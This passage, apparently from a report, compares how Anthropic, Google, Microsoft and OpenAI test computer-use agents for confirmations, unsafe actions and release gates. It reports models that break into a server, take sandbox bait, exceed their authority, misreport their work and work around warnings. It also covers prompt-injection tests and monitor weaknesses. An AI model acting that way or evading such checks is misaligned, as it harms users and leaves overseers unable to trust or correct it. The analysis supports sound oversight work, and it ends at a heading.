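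Anthropic's system cards had described this type of behavior before the October report. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.6 was overly agentic when it operated a computer, and that its usual alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces. In October, the company extended that training to computer use, which addresses this weakness. Anthropic's September assessment also noted that previous cards had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning.

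Readers of the cards would still have had trouble predicting the October cases. Mythos Preview, which broke into the university's server, had failed only 0.8% of the time in the test of destructive actions. That test measures damage, and the model destroyed nothing on the server, so the break-in wouldn't have counted as a failure. The sandbox test is much closer to what happened. In that test, Mythos 5, the model behind the map and dashboard cases, used the bait in 39% of scenarios.

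Anthropic's overall risk assessments were more reassuring than the detailed findings. In the July card for Opus 5, it reported "no new concerning alignment properties" and referred to its assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By November, the rating had risen to "low" for Mythos 5.2, although that model misbehaved in honeypot tests far less often than Mythos 5 had. The rating can rise while the rate of misbehavior falls because it concerns unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations and also depends on how capable a model is.

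thezvi sees a weakness in how Anthropic argues for these ratings. It presents the risk of each new model as a change from the last one, and he fears that this format will keep old arguments alive after they have stopped being credible. The summaries of the alignment results have a similar problem. "Substantially reduced" is good news about Opus 4.8 only to someone who knows how Opus 4.7 behaved.

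Readers can't calculate the missing rates from the October cases either. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behavior, and the company presented the cases as examples from a review that was still under way. A single break-in could be one in a hundred attempts at that task or one in ten thousand, and those rates would mean very different risks for a customer who gives Claude a browser.

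## Google's and Microsoft's computer-use models

Google runs a separate safety system that flags risky actions and relies on each developer's software to pause for confirmation, while Microsoft trains the model itself to stop. Google's card for its first computer-use model gives no rate of confirmations or unsafe actions. Microsoft has published one small test, in which its agent stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks.

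### How Google checks a proposed action

Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as a separate model in October 2025 and built computer use into its main Gemini Flash model in June 2026. Its most capable model with the feature is now Gemini 4 Argon, whose card it last updated on October 13, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index.

These models never touch the mouse. They propose actions, and a program written by the developer carries them out. Google's *Computer use* guide for developers describes the exchange, which for a risky click goes as follows:

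1. The developer's program sends Google the user's request and a screenshot.
2. The model proposes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates.
3. Google's safety system classifies the action as allowed, blocked or requiring confirmation, and Google sends this decision back with the proposed action.
4. If the action requires confirmation, the program should ask the user and wait.
5. If the user agrees, the program clicks, takes a new screenshot and sends it to Google with a field that acknowledges the safety decision.

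Google decides when a confirmation is necessary, but the developer has to make the program wait for it. Google sends the click instruction and the warning together, so a program that doesn't check for warnings will click without asking the user. Only at step 5 does Google return an error because the acknowledgement is missing. A GitHub user, anant-acog, reported this error. It interrupts the agent, but the program may already have bought the shoes by then.

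A program can also acknowledge the warning without asking anyone. The sample code in Google's guide prints the warning and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an agent that approved its own purchases. The acknowledgement is a single true-or-false field, so Google can't tell from it whether a person was involved. The remaining protection is in Google's terms, which prohibit developers from bypassing required human confirmation, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025).

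The developer also decides what happens after the user refuses an action. Google Cloud's *Computer use model and tool* page suggests that the program might send the model different feedback or end the interaction. If the agent continues, the user depends on the model not to look for another way to do the same thing.

### Which actions Google flags

The safety system has seven categories: financial transactions, changes to sensitive records, communication, account creation, changes to files and other data, cookie and privacy prompts, and legal agreements. Developers can switch some of them off, much as they can rewrite OpenAI's confirmation policy, but they may still get confirmation requests afterward. Google added a warning about this on June 25, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

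As a second check, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to follow a developer's written instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. The guide's sample instructions have the agent fill in a form or write a message, then stop before the final click. They cover more than the seven categories, including logging in to any account and downloading any file. They also have the agent hand over to the user if it gets stuck in a loop, a kind of stopping that OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra don't measure.

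An agent that follows these instructions strictly could send the user many confirmation requests. If it compares prices in ten shops, it might have to ask about ten cookie banners before it reaches a checkout.

It isn't clear how many of these safeguards Google still requires. In the 2025 card, Google says its monitoring system requires confirmation before high-stakes actions. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) lists confirmation as one of two "optional enterprise safeguard systems." The other stops a task when it detects a prompt injection. According to the current guide, injection detection is off unless the developer turns it on.

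### Google's scores measure whether the agent finishes

The 2025 card reports how often the agent completes tasks.

| Benchmark | Official leaderboard | Measured by Browserbase | Measured by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 69.0% | 65.7% | – |
| WebVoyager (websites) | 88.9% | 79.9% | – |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | – | – | 69.7% |

Google's card contains no figures for unsafe actions, confirmations or stopping. Google warns that the model may click the wrong button or take an irreversible action that harms the user. It lists several kinds of safety testing, including attempts by specialist teams to find weaknesses, but gives no results from them. Instead, it relies on the evaluations it reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general model from which it developed this one. An evaluation of a general model is unlikely to show how often a browser agent makes a payment without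 asking the user first.

Google also left the model out of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks, arguing that the model can only control browsers and mobile interfaces. That may be reasonable for catastrophic risks, but mistaken purchases and emails happen in those interfaces.

Quiros's announcement gives no safety figures either. It mentions training against prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* found no published research or red-team results to support the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash's capability is better documented. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that it scored 78.4 on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, while GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4.

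Google now recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for computer use. For more on the model's limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and so on through 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash.

Anthropic reported a 9.2% attack success rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This rate measures only resistance to prompt injection, so it can't be used as a confirmation score.

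### Microsoft's critical points

Microsoft's Fara-7B is small enough to run on a user's own computer. Microsoft published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and test it. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, describe how they trained it to stop at "critical points." A critical point comes just before a binding step that needs the user's permission, because the agent would have to do one of the following:

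- use personal information, such as a name or card number, to complete a transaction
- communicate as a person would, for example by sending an email or applying for a job
- do something that is difficult to reverse

When Fara-7B books a restaurant, for example, it chooses the place, date and time but stops before it clicks "Reserve."

Fara-7B learned this from recorded runs in which one model browsed and another supervised. When the supervisor judged that a run had reached a critical point, the system disabled every action except stopping. The browsing model then had to explain why it couldn't continue, and Fara-7B was trained on those explanations as well as the actions. Because the runs stopped there, the training included no examples of what comes after a critical point. Awadallah and colleagues warn that Fara-7B may not behave as expected after one, so a user who tells it to go ahead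 and pay is relying on untested behavior.

### Nineteen stops in 23 tasks

Awadallah and colleagues tested whether Fara-7B stops before critical points by giving it 23 tasks, such as buying an air fryer or messaging a new colleague, on replicas of popular websites. It did so in 19 tasks. In two of the four failures, it marked emails as read. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked, and in the last, it published a post without confirmation.

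Four failures in 23 tasks are compatible with a true failure rate from 5% to 39%. The rate also depends on which actions count as critical. Marking an email as read is easy to undo, and few users would want to confirm a "like" they had just requested. If only the published post counts, the failure rate drops from 17% to 4%.

A more serious problem is that the test records only where the agent halted. An agent that gave up on the first page would get a perfect score. Fara-7B often fails at its tasks (it completed 38.4% of those in WebTailBench, Microsoft's own benchmark), and Awadallah and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 runs reached the critical point. The test also has no tasks where stopping would be wrong, so it can't detect unnecessary confirmations.

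Microsoft tested refusals separately, on 111 harmful requests that it wrote. Fara-7B refused 81.9% of them, compared with 69.3% for the computer-use model that OpenAI offered developers. On AgentHarm-Chat, a test by other researchers, the rates were 94.2% and 84.6%. When Microsoft added more refusal examples to the training data, the model began to refuse harmless requests, such as one for the best sushi restaurant in New York. The final training data included only 3,149 refusals among 1.8 million samples.

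Fara-7B avoided harmful behavior in nine of 13 further tasks with phishing attempts and other traps. In the other four, it followed links to local or cached files, and the browser's sandbox stopped it.

### Fara1.5 asks and then acts

Fara1.5, Microsoft's successor model, comes in three sizes. It asks the user a question at a critical point and, once it has approval, can continue and complete the task. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight types using three yes-or-no questions: whether the user has already permitted the irreversible step, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal data.

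In four of the eight types, the user has given permission in advance, and the agent should submit without asking again. For example, a user asks the agent to book a flight and ends the request with "You have my permission to submit the purchase." The agent asks for missing details, such as dates, and then buys the ticket, possibly at a price the user has never seen. OpenAI's guide recommends asking immediately before a payment. This purchase would therefore count as correct under Microsoft's rules but as a missed confirmation under OpenAI's, so the two companies' recall figures would not be comparable even if both published them.

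Awadallah and colleagues reran the 2025 stopping test and report that all three models remained "in line with Fara-7B," without giving a figure. With only 23 tasks, that phrase could describe a wide range of results. Fara-7B stopped in 19 tasks, and another model's count would have to fall to about half of the 23 before the difference was clearly more than chance.

The old test is also a poor fit for the new model. Fara1.5 is supposed to ask, wait and then act on the answer, but the old test only checks where the model stops, so it can't show whether the model would comply if the user refused. The capability tests don't show this either. Whenever the model asked a question in those tests, Microsoft's software sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without crossing a critical point, so no simulated user ever approved or declined a purchase.

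All three models refused all 111 harmful requests. Microsoft had trained them on reworded versions of the same 111 requests, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones. Microsoft also tested the models on an internal set of harmful requests and prompt injections. It reports an improvement over Fara-7B on direct requests but gives no rates.

### What outsiders can rerun

Because the weights are public, outsiders can check much of this. Microsoft published all 23 prompts from the stopping test, and the replica websites come from REAL, a benchmark by other researchers. An outsider could supply the missing figure for Fara1.5, or run Fara-7B on hundreds of new tasks. Microsoft estimates that Fara-7B costs 2.5 to 7 cents a task, so 1,000 runs would cost less than $100. The model writes a short thought before each action, which would help show whether it stopped because it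 recognized a critical point or because it could not work out how to continue.

Microsoft used an automated judge to measure Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager and got 73.5%. Browserbase, which hosts browser sessions for agents, had people judge the model's work on the same benchmark and measured a success rate of 62%.

Outside researchers would still lack some information. Microsoft lists the 23 tasks but not the exact critical point in each, so an outsider might score the same run differently. The internal red-team set is private. Microsoft announced the release of the weights and WebTailBench, but not of the training runs. A researcher would need those runs to check how closely they resemble the tests. Researchers also couldn't learn from the weights how often real users approve a mistake.

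Outsiders can also test Gemini, but only the versions Google currently offers. The guide no longer lists the model from the 2025 card among those that support computer use. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded Fara-7B can test it indefinitely.

### Ignoring the signal

The designs differ most when a developer's program does nothing with the signal it receives.

| | Google's safety system | Fara-7B | Fara1.5 |
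|---|---|---|---|
| What decides that approval is needed | a system separate from the model | the model | the model |
| What the program receives | the proposed action, with a warning | a notice that the run has ended | a question for the user |
| What happens if the program ignores it | the action goes ahead | nothing | nothing until someone replies |

Microsoft's design is safer when developers are careless, because the order isn't placed if no one answers the confirmation request. It offers little protection against a developer determined to bypass that step, who could program an automatic "yes" or retrain the model to skip the request. Fara1.5's license permits such changes.

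Google's design has the advantage when the model itself makes a mistake. If Fara1.5 doesn't recognize that a button completes a purchase, no built-in second system will flag the click. Google's safety system might catch the same mistake by Google's model, unless it misreads the page in the same way.

A useful score for Google would therefore have to cover the developer's program as well as the safety system:

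share of risky actions that reach the user = recall of the safety system × share of flagged actions on which the program pauses

If the safety system caught 95% of risky actions and programs paused on 80% of those, users would see only 76% of risky actions. Google could measure the first rate itself, but it could measure the second only for its own sample program, not for every program developers write.

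A test of Fara1.5 would need simulated users who sometimes approve, sometimes refuse and sometimes don't answer. The agent should do only what the user approved, drop what the user refused, and wait if no answer comes. Only runs that reach the critical point would count, and some tasks should include permission in advance so that the test also catches needless questions.

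## Which results stopped a release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. This appears to be the only time a developer has publicly stopped a release over the kinds of failures these system cards cover. OpenAI published neither the scores nor the standard the model missed.

A blocking threshold is a result, set in advance, that a model must reach before its developer uses or releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published one for confirmations, unsafe actions, stopping or honeypot tasks. OpenAI has internal gates but keeps their pass marks private. In other cases, a developer fixed a problem before launch, or reported a result and launched anyway.

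| Result | What the developer did | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Operator asked for 92% of the required confirmations | Launched, with no stated consequence | None published |
| ChatGPT agent refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks than o3 Operator | Launched, with no stated consequence | None published |
| Opus 4.6 was overly agentic when it operated a computer | Launched, after judging the increase too small to matter | None published |
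| Fara-7B stopped in time on 19 of 23 tasks | Released, with no stated consequence | None published |
| Testers found problems with how dots asked for confirmation | Rewrote the policy, retested some scenarios and launched | None published |
| Alignment tests of Astra models before employees used them | Made internal use depend on the tests | Internal |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Shelved the release | Internal |

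### Operator's release rule

OpenAI had a firm release rule when it launched Operator, but the rule covered risks other than those measured by honeypot and confirmation tests. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe harms, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated "medium" or lower, after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated Operator medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

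Some of these ratings were based on test scores. Operator completed 1% of a set of biological design and lab tasks, which OpenAI counted as low risk. The autonomy rating depended on whether Operator scored above 10% on all three main tasks. It rented a powerful server in 60% of attempts but failed every attempt at the other two tasks, so OpenAI rated this risk low as well.

OpenAI set no such threshold for confirmation recall. It wrote that asking for confirmation at the measured rate "significantly reduces the risk of harm from model mistakes," a description that could apply equally to a recall of 85% or 97%.

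Three months later, OpenAI changed the rule. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It can release a model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A risk must be severe to be tracked, so a mistake such as an unwanted $31 grocery order wouldn't qualify. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards are closer to agents acting without permission, but OpenAI listed both only as research areas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for models covered by the EU's AI Act, overlaps with this policy and also concerns catastrophic risk.

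OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release because it concluded that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It strengthened safeguards during the delay and planned to limit the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The published thresholds leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI doesn't define "many," and it combined benchmarks with expert assessments to reach its conclusion about Astra.

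### ChatGPT agent's lower scores

As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI took no comparable step when it measured declines in the agent's behavior. It reported in the system card that the agent was worse than o3 Operator at refusing high-stakes financial tasks and resisting data theft, but still launched it.

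The launch was defensible, because watch mode and other safeguards covered some of the same risks and the agent had improved on other tests. But OpenAI didn't explain alongside the scores why the declines were acceptable, or how large a decline would have been unacceptable. A year later it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had overwritten users' work more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's tests.

### The gate before internal use

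Employees use an AI model before customers do, so it can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who found it encouraging that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own research.

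This model's behavior in use stopped its release. A cutoff on the existing tests would not have caught the failures, because those tests didn't measure them.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered some of that evidence. For Astra models, OpenAI also introduced what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations," which it runs before employees can widely use a model as a coding agent. A period of restricted use also comes before wider access.

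In its account of this gate, OpenAI doesn't say which tests the gate includes, what score counts as a pass, who may grant an exception, or whether Astra passed the first time. The gate probably has some kind of pass mark, since OpenAI wrote before the launch that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds."

In OpenAI's published test results, Astra still worked around 19% of the warnings. If the warnings test was part of the gate, either the pass mark allowed a 19% workaround rate or OpenAI made an exception. If it wasn't, employees could get a model without it having to pass a test for this behavior.

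OpenAI published one numerical rule for stopping an agent, but it applies to live activity rather than test scores. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule may have applied soon afterward, on September 20, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours. Outsiders can make this comparison only because OpenAI had published the limit.

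By November, OpenAI had extended its reviews to every stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. Reviewers assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may examine their conclusions, and an OpenAI Foundation board committee oversees the process.

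### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. It dropped the plan on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference.

The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes its report at length. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that Astra 6.1 had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization," pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission and sometimes using external tools even when that might be unsafe.

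OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model pushed ahead without permission, which is at least in part a confirmation failure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the model failed to ask. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal's report didn't name the two evaluations on which the model had done worse.

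NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness," which includes giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement may well be connected to the model exceeding its authority, since an agent that gives up less easily has more chances to do so. Jain described a trade-off, and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it reports its work.

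She did not say what threshold a model must meet for release. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a shelved model's scores tend to stay private, and readers mostly see scores from models that passed.

Other releases give a little evidence about OpenAI's standard for release. Two models on the market, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had misaligned outcome rates of 8.0% and 3.0% in the workplace tests. If OpenAI applied the same standard to all three models on those tests, GPT-6.1 Astra must have scored worse than 8.0%. OpenAI had probably raised its standard since July instead, or it compares each new model mainly with the last one.

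Regressions don't always stop a release either. In November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. This resembles one of the two faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The decline may have been smaller this time, or the scope failures may have been decisive in September, but readers can't tell without published cutoffs.

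OpenAI also gave up less by stopping the release than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so OpenAI already had a strong model to sell, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision is still good evidence that alignment results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they would do so if a competitor were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to offer.

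Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model went beyond its scope in UK AISI's pre-release simulation.

### The fix before dots launched

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. After human testers posing as coworkers, online shops and other agents found weaknesses, OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested some scenarios instead of delaying the release.

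Automated testing alone might not have led to these changes. In one automated test, an attacking model kept revising a malicious email based on how the dot reacted, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. The product would have passed a release cutoff based on that test.

The retest is weaker evidence than a new test would have been because OpenAI already knew what would go wrong, as it did when it updated Operator's injection monitor.

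OpenAI acknowledges that it launched dots with known vulnerabilities. It argues that the launch was appropriate because attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or "highly permissive prompts" from the user. Needing advanced techniques limits the number of attackers, but permissive prompts are less of an obstacle, because a user who is tired of approving actions may well tell an agent to stop asking.

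After the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They based this decision on an internal report. OpenAI's published summary of the report does not mention a minimum score that the dots had to reach in the retest.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic came closest to linking an agent's overreach to a release decision when it judged that the increase in overreach in Opus 4.6 was too small to affect deployment. A larger increase might have affected it, but Anthropic didn't specify how large.

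Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, such as "very low" or "low," are overall judgments that a reader can't convert into a maximum rate of, for example, credential theft in a honeypot test. Anthropic has also suspended internet access for internal evaluations until its safeguards are reliable enough, but this condition restricts testing rather than releases, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for the reliability it requires.

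Google left Gemini 2.5 Computer Use out of its Frontier Safety Framework, so the framework set no limit on the model's mistaken purchases or messages. The model's card also has no confirmation or unsafe-action rates that a cutoff could apply to.

Microsoft compared its Fara1.5 models with Fara-7B on its stopping test, but it never presented Fara-7B's result as a minimum.

### Fixed cutoffs or judgment

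The main argument for a fixed cutoff is that a company sets it before it knows the result. Once a model is finished, a delay costs money, and the company can make almost any score sound acceptable. A published cutoff also lets outsiders see whether the company followed it, as with the 30-minute rule.

Choosing a minimum confirmation score for release is hard because all the overall scores OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 fall between 90% and 95%. A 90% minimum would have stopped none of those models, while 95% would have stopped them all.

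A model can also pass a cutoff by luck. Suppose a rule allows at most three failures in 100 runs. A model with a true failure rate of 5% has a 26% chance of passing. If its developer makes ineffective changes and tests it twice more, the chance of at least one pass rises to 59%. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 30 failures, the model's chance of passing on one attempt falls well below 1%. A cutoff therefore needs a minimum number of runs and a rule about retesting.

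Rates measured in tests can also differ from rates in actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production.

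That finding favors comparing each model with its predecessor over using absolute cutoffs. If a test's ranking of models carries over to real use but its failure rates don't, a 5% failure rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate in use, while a rise from 5% to 10% is a useful warning. But a strict ban on regressions would stop too many models. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false alarm rate on each, a model exactly as safe as its predecessor would have a 64% chance of failing at least one.

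As an alternative, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a company weigh all the evidence together in a structured argument about risk, called a safety case, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case can include failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

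Cutoffs might not satisfy critics of OpenAI's reliance on test results. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to any broad claim about alignment based on numbers from tests of mundane tasks. thezvi warns that a developer who patches one failure after another, without finding the underlying problem, is "sitting on a time bomb." A cutoff could make this worse, because patching known failures is the quickest way to pass.

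These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but much weaker reasons to ignore a failure. A company could publish a minimum standard for a few clear-cut actions, refuse to release any model that falls short, and still use judgment about every model that passes.

Payments would be a sensible place to start, because the need for approval is rarely in doubt. A developer could require, for example, strong evidence that its agent skips fewer than one payment confirmation in 200. The agent would have to complete about 600 independent payment tasks without skipping a confirmation, roughly as many tasks as OpenAI used for all 20 categories of risky action in its first Operator test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which scored 0.98 on financial transactions, would almost certainly have failed.

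## What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders would learn little from a minimum score for payment confirmations unless they also knew how many payments the developer had tested, how it had graded the runs, and whether it had changed the test since the last model. Developers often leave this information out of their system cards. Depending on what is missing, it can be hard to tell how certain a score is, what it covers, or how the model compares with its predecessor or with the product that customers use.

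### How certain a score is

OpenAI sometimes gives a confidence interval, which lets readers estimate how many prompts a test used. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it reports that the model refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. An interval that wide implies roughly 350 prompts. The workplace table in the same card gives no interval or count for any of its 64 rates, which include those for unauthorized transactions and leaks.

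Readers can occasionally work out a minimum number of runs from rounded percentages. The online guide's page *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists failure rates of 25.0%, 8.2% and 0.8% for three Claude models on Anthropic's destructive-action test. If each model had the same number of runs, it would take at least 244 per model to produce all three percentages.

This doesn't work for a rate of 0%, because no failures in any number of runs gives 0%. Seven of Astra's 16 rates in the workplace table are 0.0%. Suppose an agent gets 10,000 chances a year to delete something it shouldn't, and never did so in testing. The table gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence.

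| Independent test runs, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrongful deletions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

All three tests would appear in a system card as 0%. Without the count, a customer can't tell whether to plan for 30 deletions or 1,400.

Even a count can mislead if the developer ran the same few tasks over and over. Take the sales manager who wants a price list sent to Harbor, when two customers have Harbor in their names. If the wrong one comes first in the address book, the agent may well pick it in nearly every run. Fifty runs would measure how the agent handles that address book very precisely, but they would reveal little about how it handles another company's. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

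effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one task are. *ρ* is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. With 20 tasks, 50 runs of each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the thousand runs give about as much information as 39 independent ones. Seeing no failures would then be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%, rather than 0.3%. Developers could estimate *ρ* from an older model that did fail, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders would need the results for each task.

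Grading adds errors that more runs will not remove. On one test of hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. OpenAI presumably looked into this score because it had dropped. It would have had less reason to look into an error that raised a score, or one that affected every model equally.

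A small rate of grading error could account for much of the shortfall in OpenAI's confirmation scores. If an agent asked for confirmation in 98% of the cases that required it, and the grader wrongly failed 5% of those requests, the published recall would be 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, which is about what OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6. These figures are invented, but outsiders can't rule them out, and OpenAI has blamed scoring errors for many of ChatGPT agent's apparent failures.

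The monitor in OpenAI's simulation of coding work also makes mistakes. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and synthetic cases written to check the monitor have ever triggered its highest severity level. OpenAI reports 34 flags for Astra at the next level down without giving a false-alarm rate, so some of the 34 may be harmless. The number of severe actions the monitor missed is unknown.

### What a score covers

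In the April card, GPT-5.5 scores 0.98 for "high-stakes communication" and 0.94 for "general confirmation," but OpenAI doesn't define either category. A clinic that wants an agent to message patients about their appointments has to guess which score applies. If these scores measure recall, the agent would miss about one required confirmation in 50 under the first and one in 17 under the second.

Developers also select test cases for difficulty, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use and can exaggerate progress. For example, two equally safe models might each mishandle a random 10% of tasks. If the developer builds its test from the tasks the older model got wrong, the older model will fail 100% of the test and the newer one only 10%.

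A similar problem affects OpenAI's jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns readers to expect low scores from the older models, but it doesn't say which model it used while revising the message board test to provoke bad behavior. If it used Sol, the drop from Sol's 52% to Astra's zero on that test probably overstates the improvement.

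### Whether a new model is better

When a developer changes a test between system cards, the scores can no longer be compared. This happened when OpenAI published lower scores for two Operator models in July 2025. OpenAI handled its September 2026 revision of the Auto-review test better, labeling the change and also publishing new scores for the older models.

The model may also have changed. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for released models may come from later versions of those models. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a September table may therefore differ from the version OpenAI released in July. When its score changes, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from the test, the model or chance.

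Overlap between training and testing is harder to detect. Readers can discount the perfect refusal scores of Microsoft's Fara1.5 models only because Microsoft disclosed that it had trained them on reworded versions of the test. OpenAI avoided such overlap in some of its Astra tests by writing them after training had ended, and it generated half of its jailbreak prompts with an attacking model that it had not used in training. It offers no similar assurance about the confirmation scores in the GPT-5.5 card, although it trains its models to follow confirmation policies.

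Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, did not find it encouraging that several specific misbehaviors had fallen from high rates to almost zero in Astra. An outsider would have to see which tasks OpenAI used in training, and how closely they resembled the tests, to judge whether Astra had learned a general respect for limits or something narrower.

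### What customers get

Results for a model alone can differ from results for the product in either direction. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including resistance to prompt injection, but reported that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Someone who saw only the product results would have missed the decline, which would still have affected a company that built its own agent on Opus 4.8 without those safeguards.

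Customers can also buy variants that the developer has not fully tested. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, and the card for that release covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. A month later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk, but the confirmation table has no column for Pro.

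This assumption is reasonable for many tests, since more computing power doesn't undo a model's training. But settings can matter a great deal for agents. For example, prompt injections succeeded far more often against Opus 5 when it didn't reason before acting. Testing Pro on even a hundred payment tasks would show whether it was drastically worse at asking for confirmation.

When OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, it published an appendix that covers Auto-review, warnings and the honeypot, but not the workplace tests. A company that chose GPT-6 Sol to save money would have found Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions in the card, but not GPT-6 Sol's.

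### Four developers side by side

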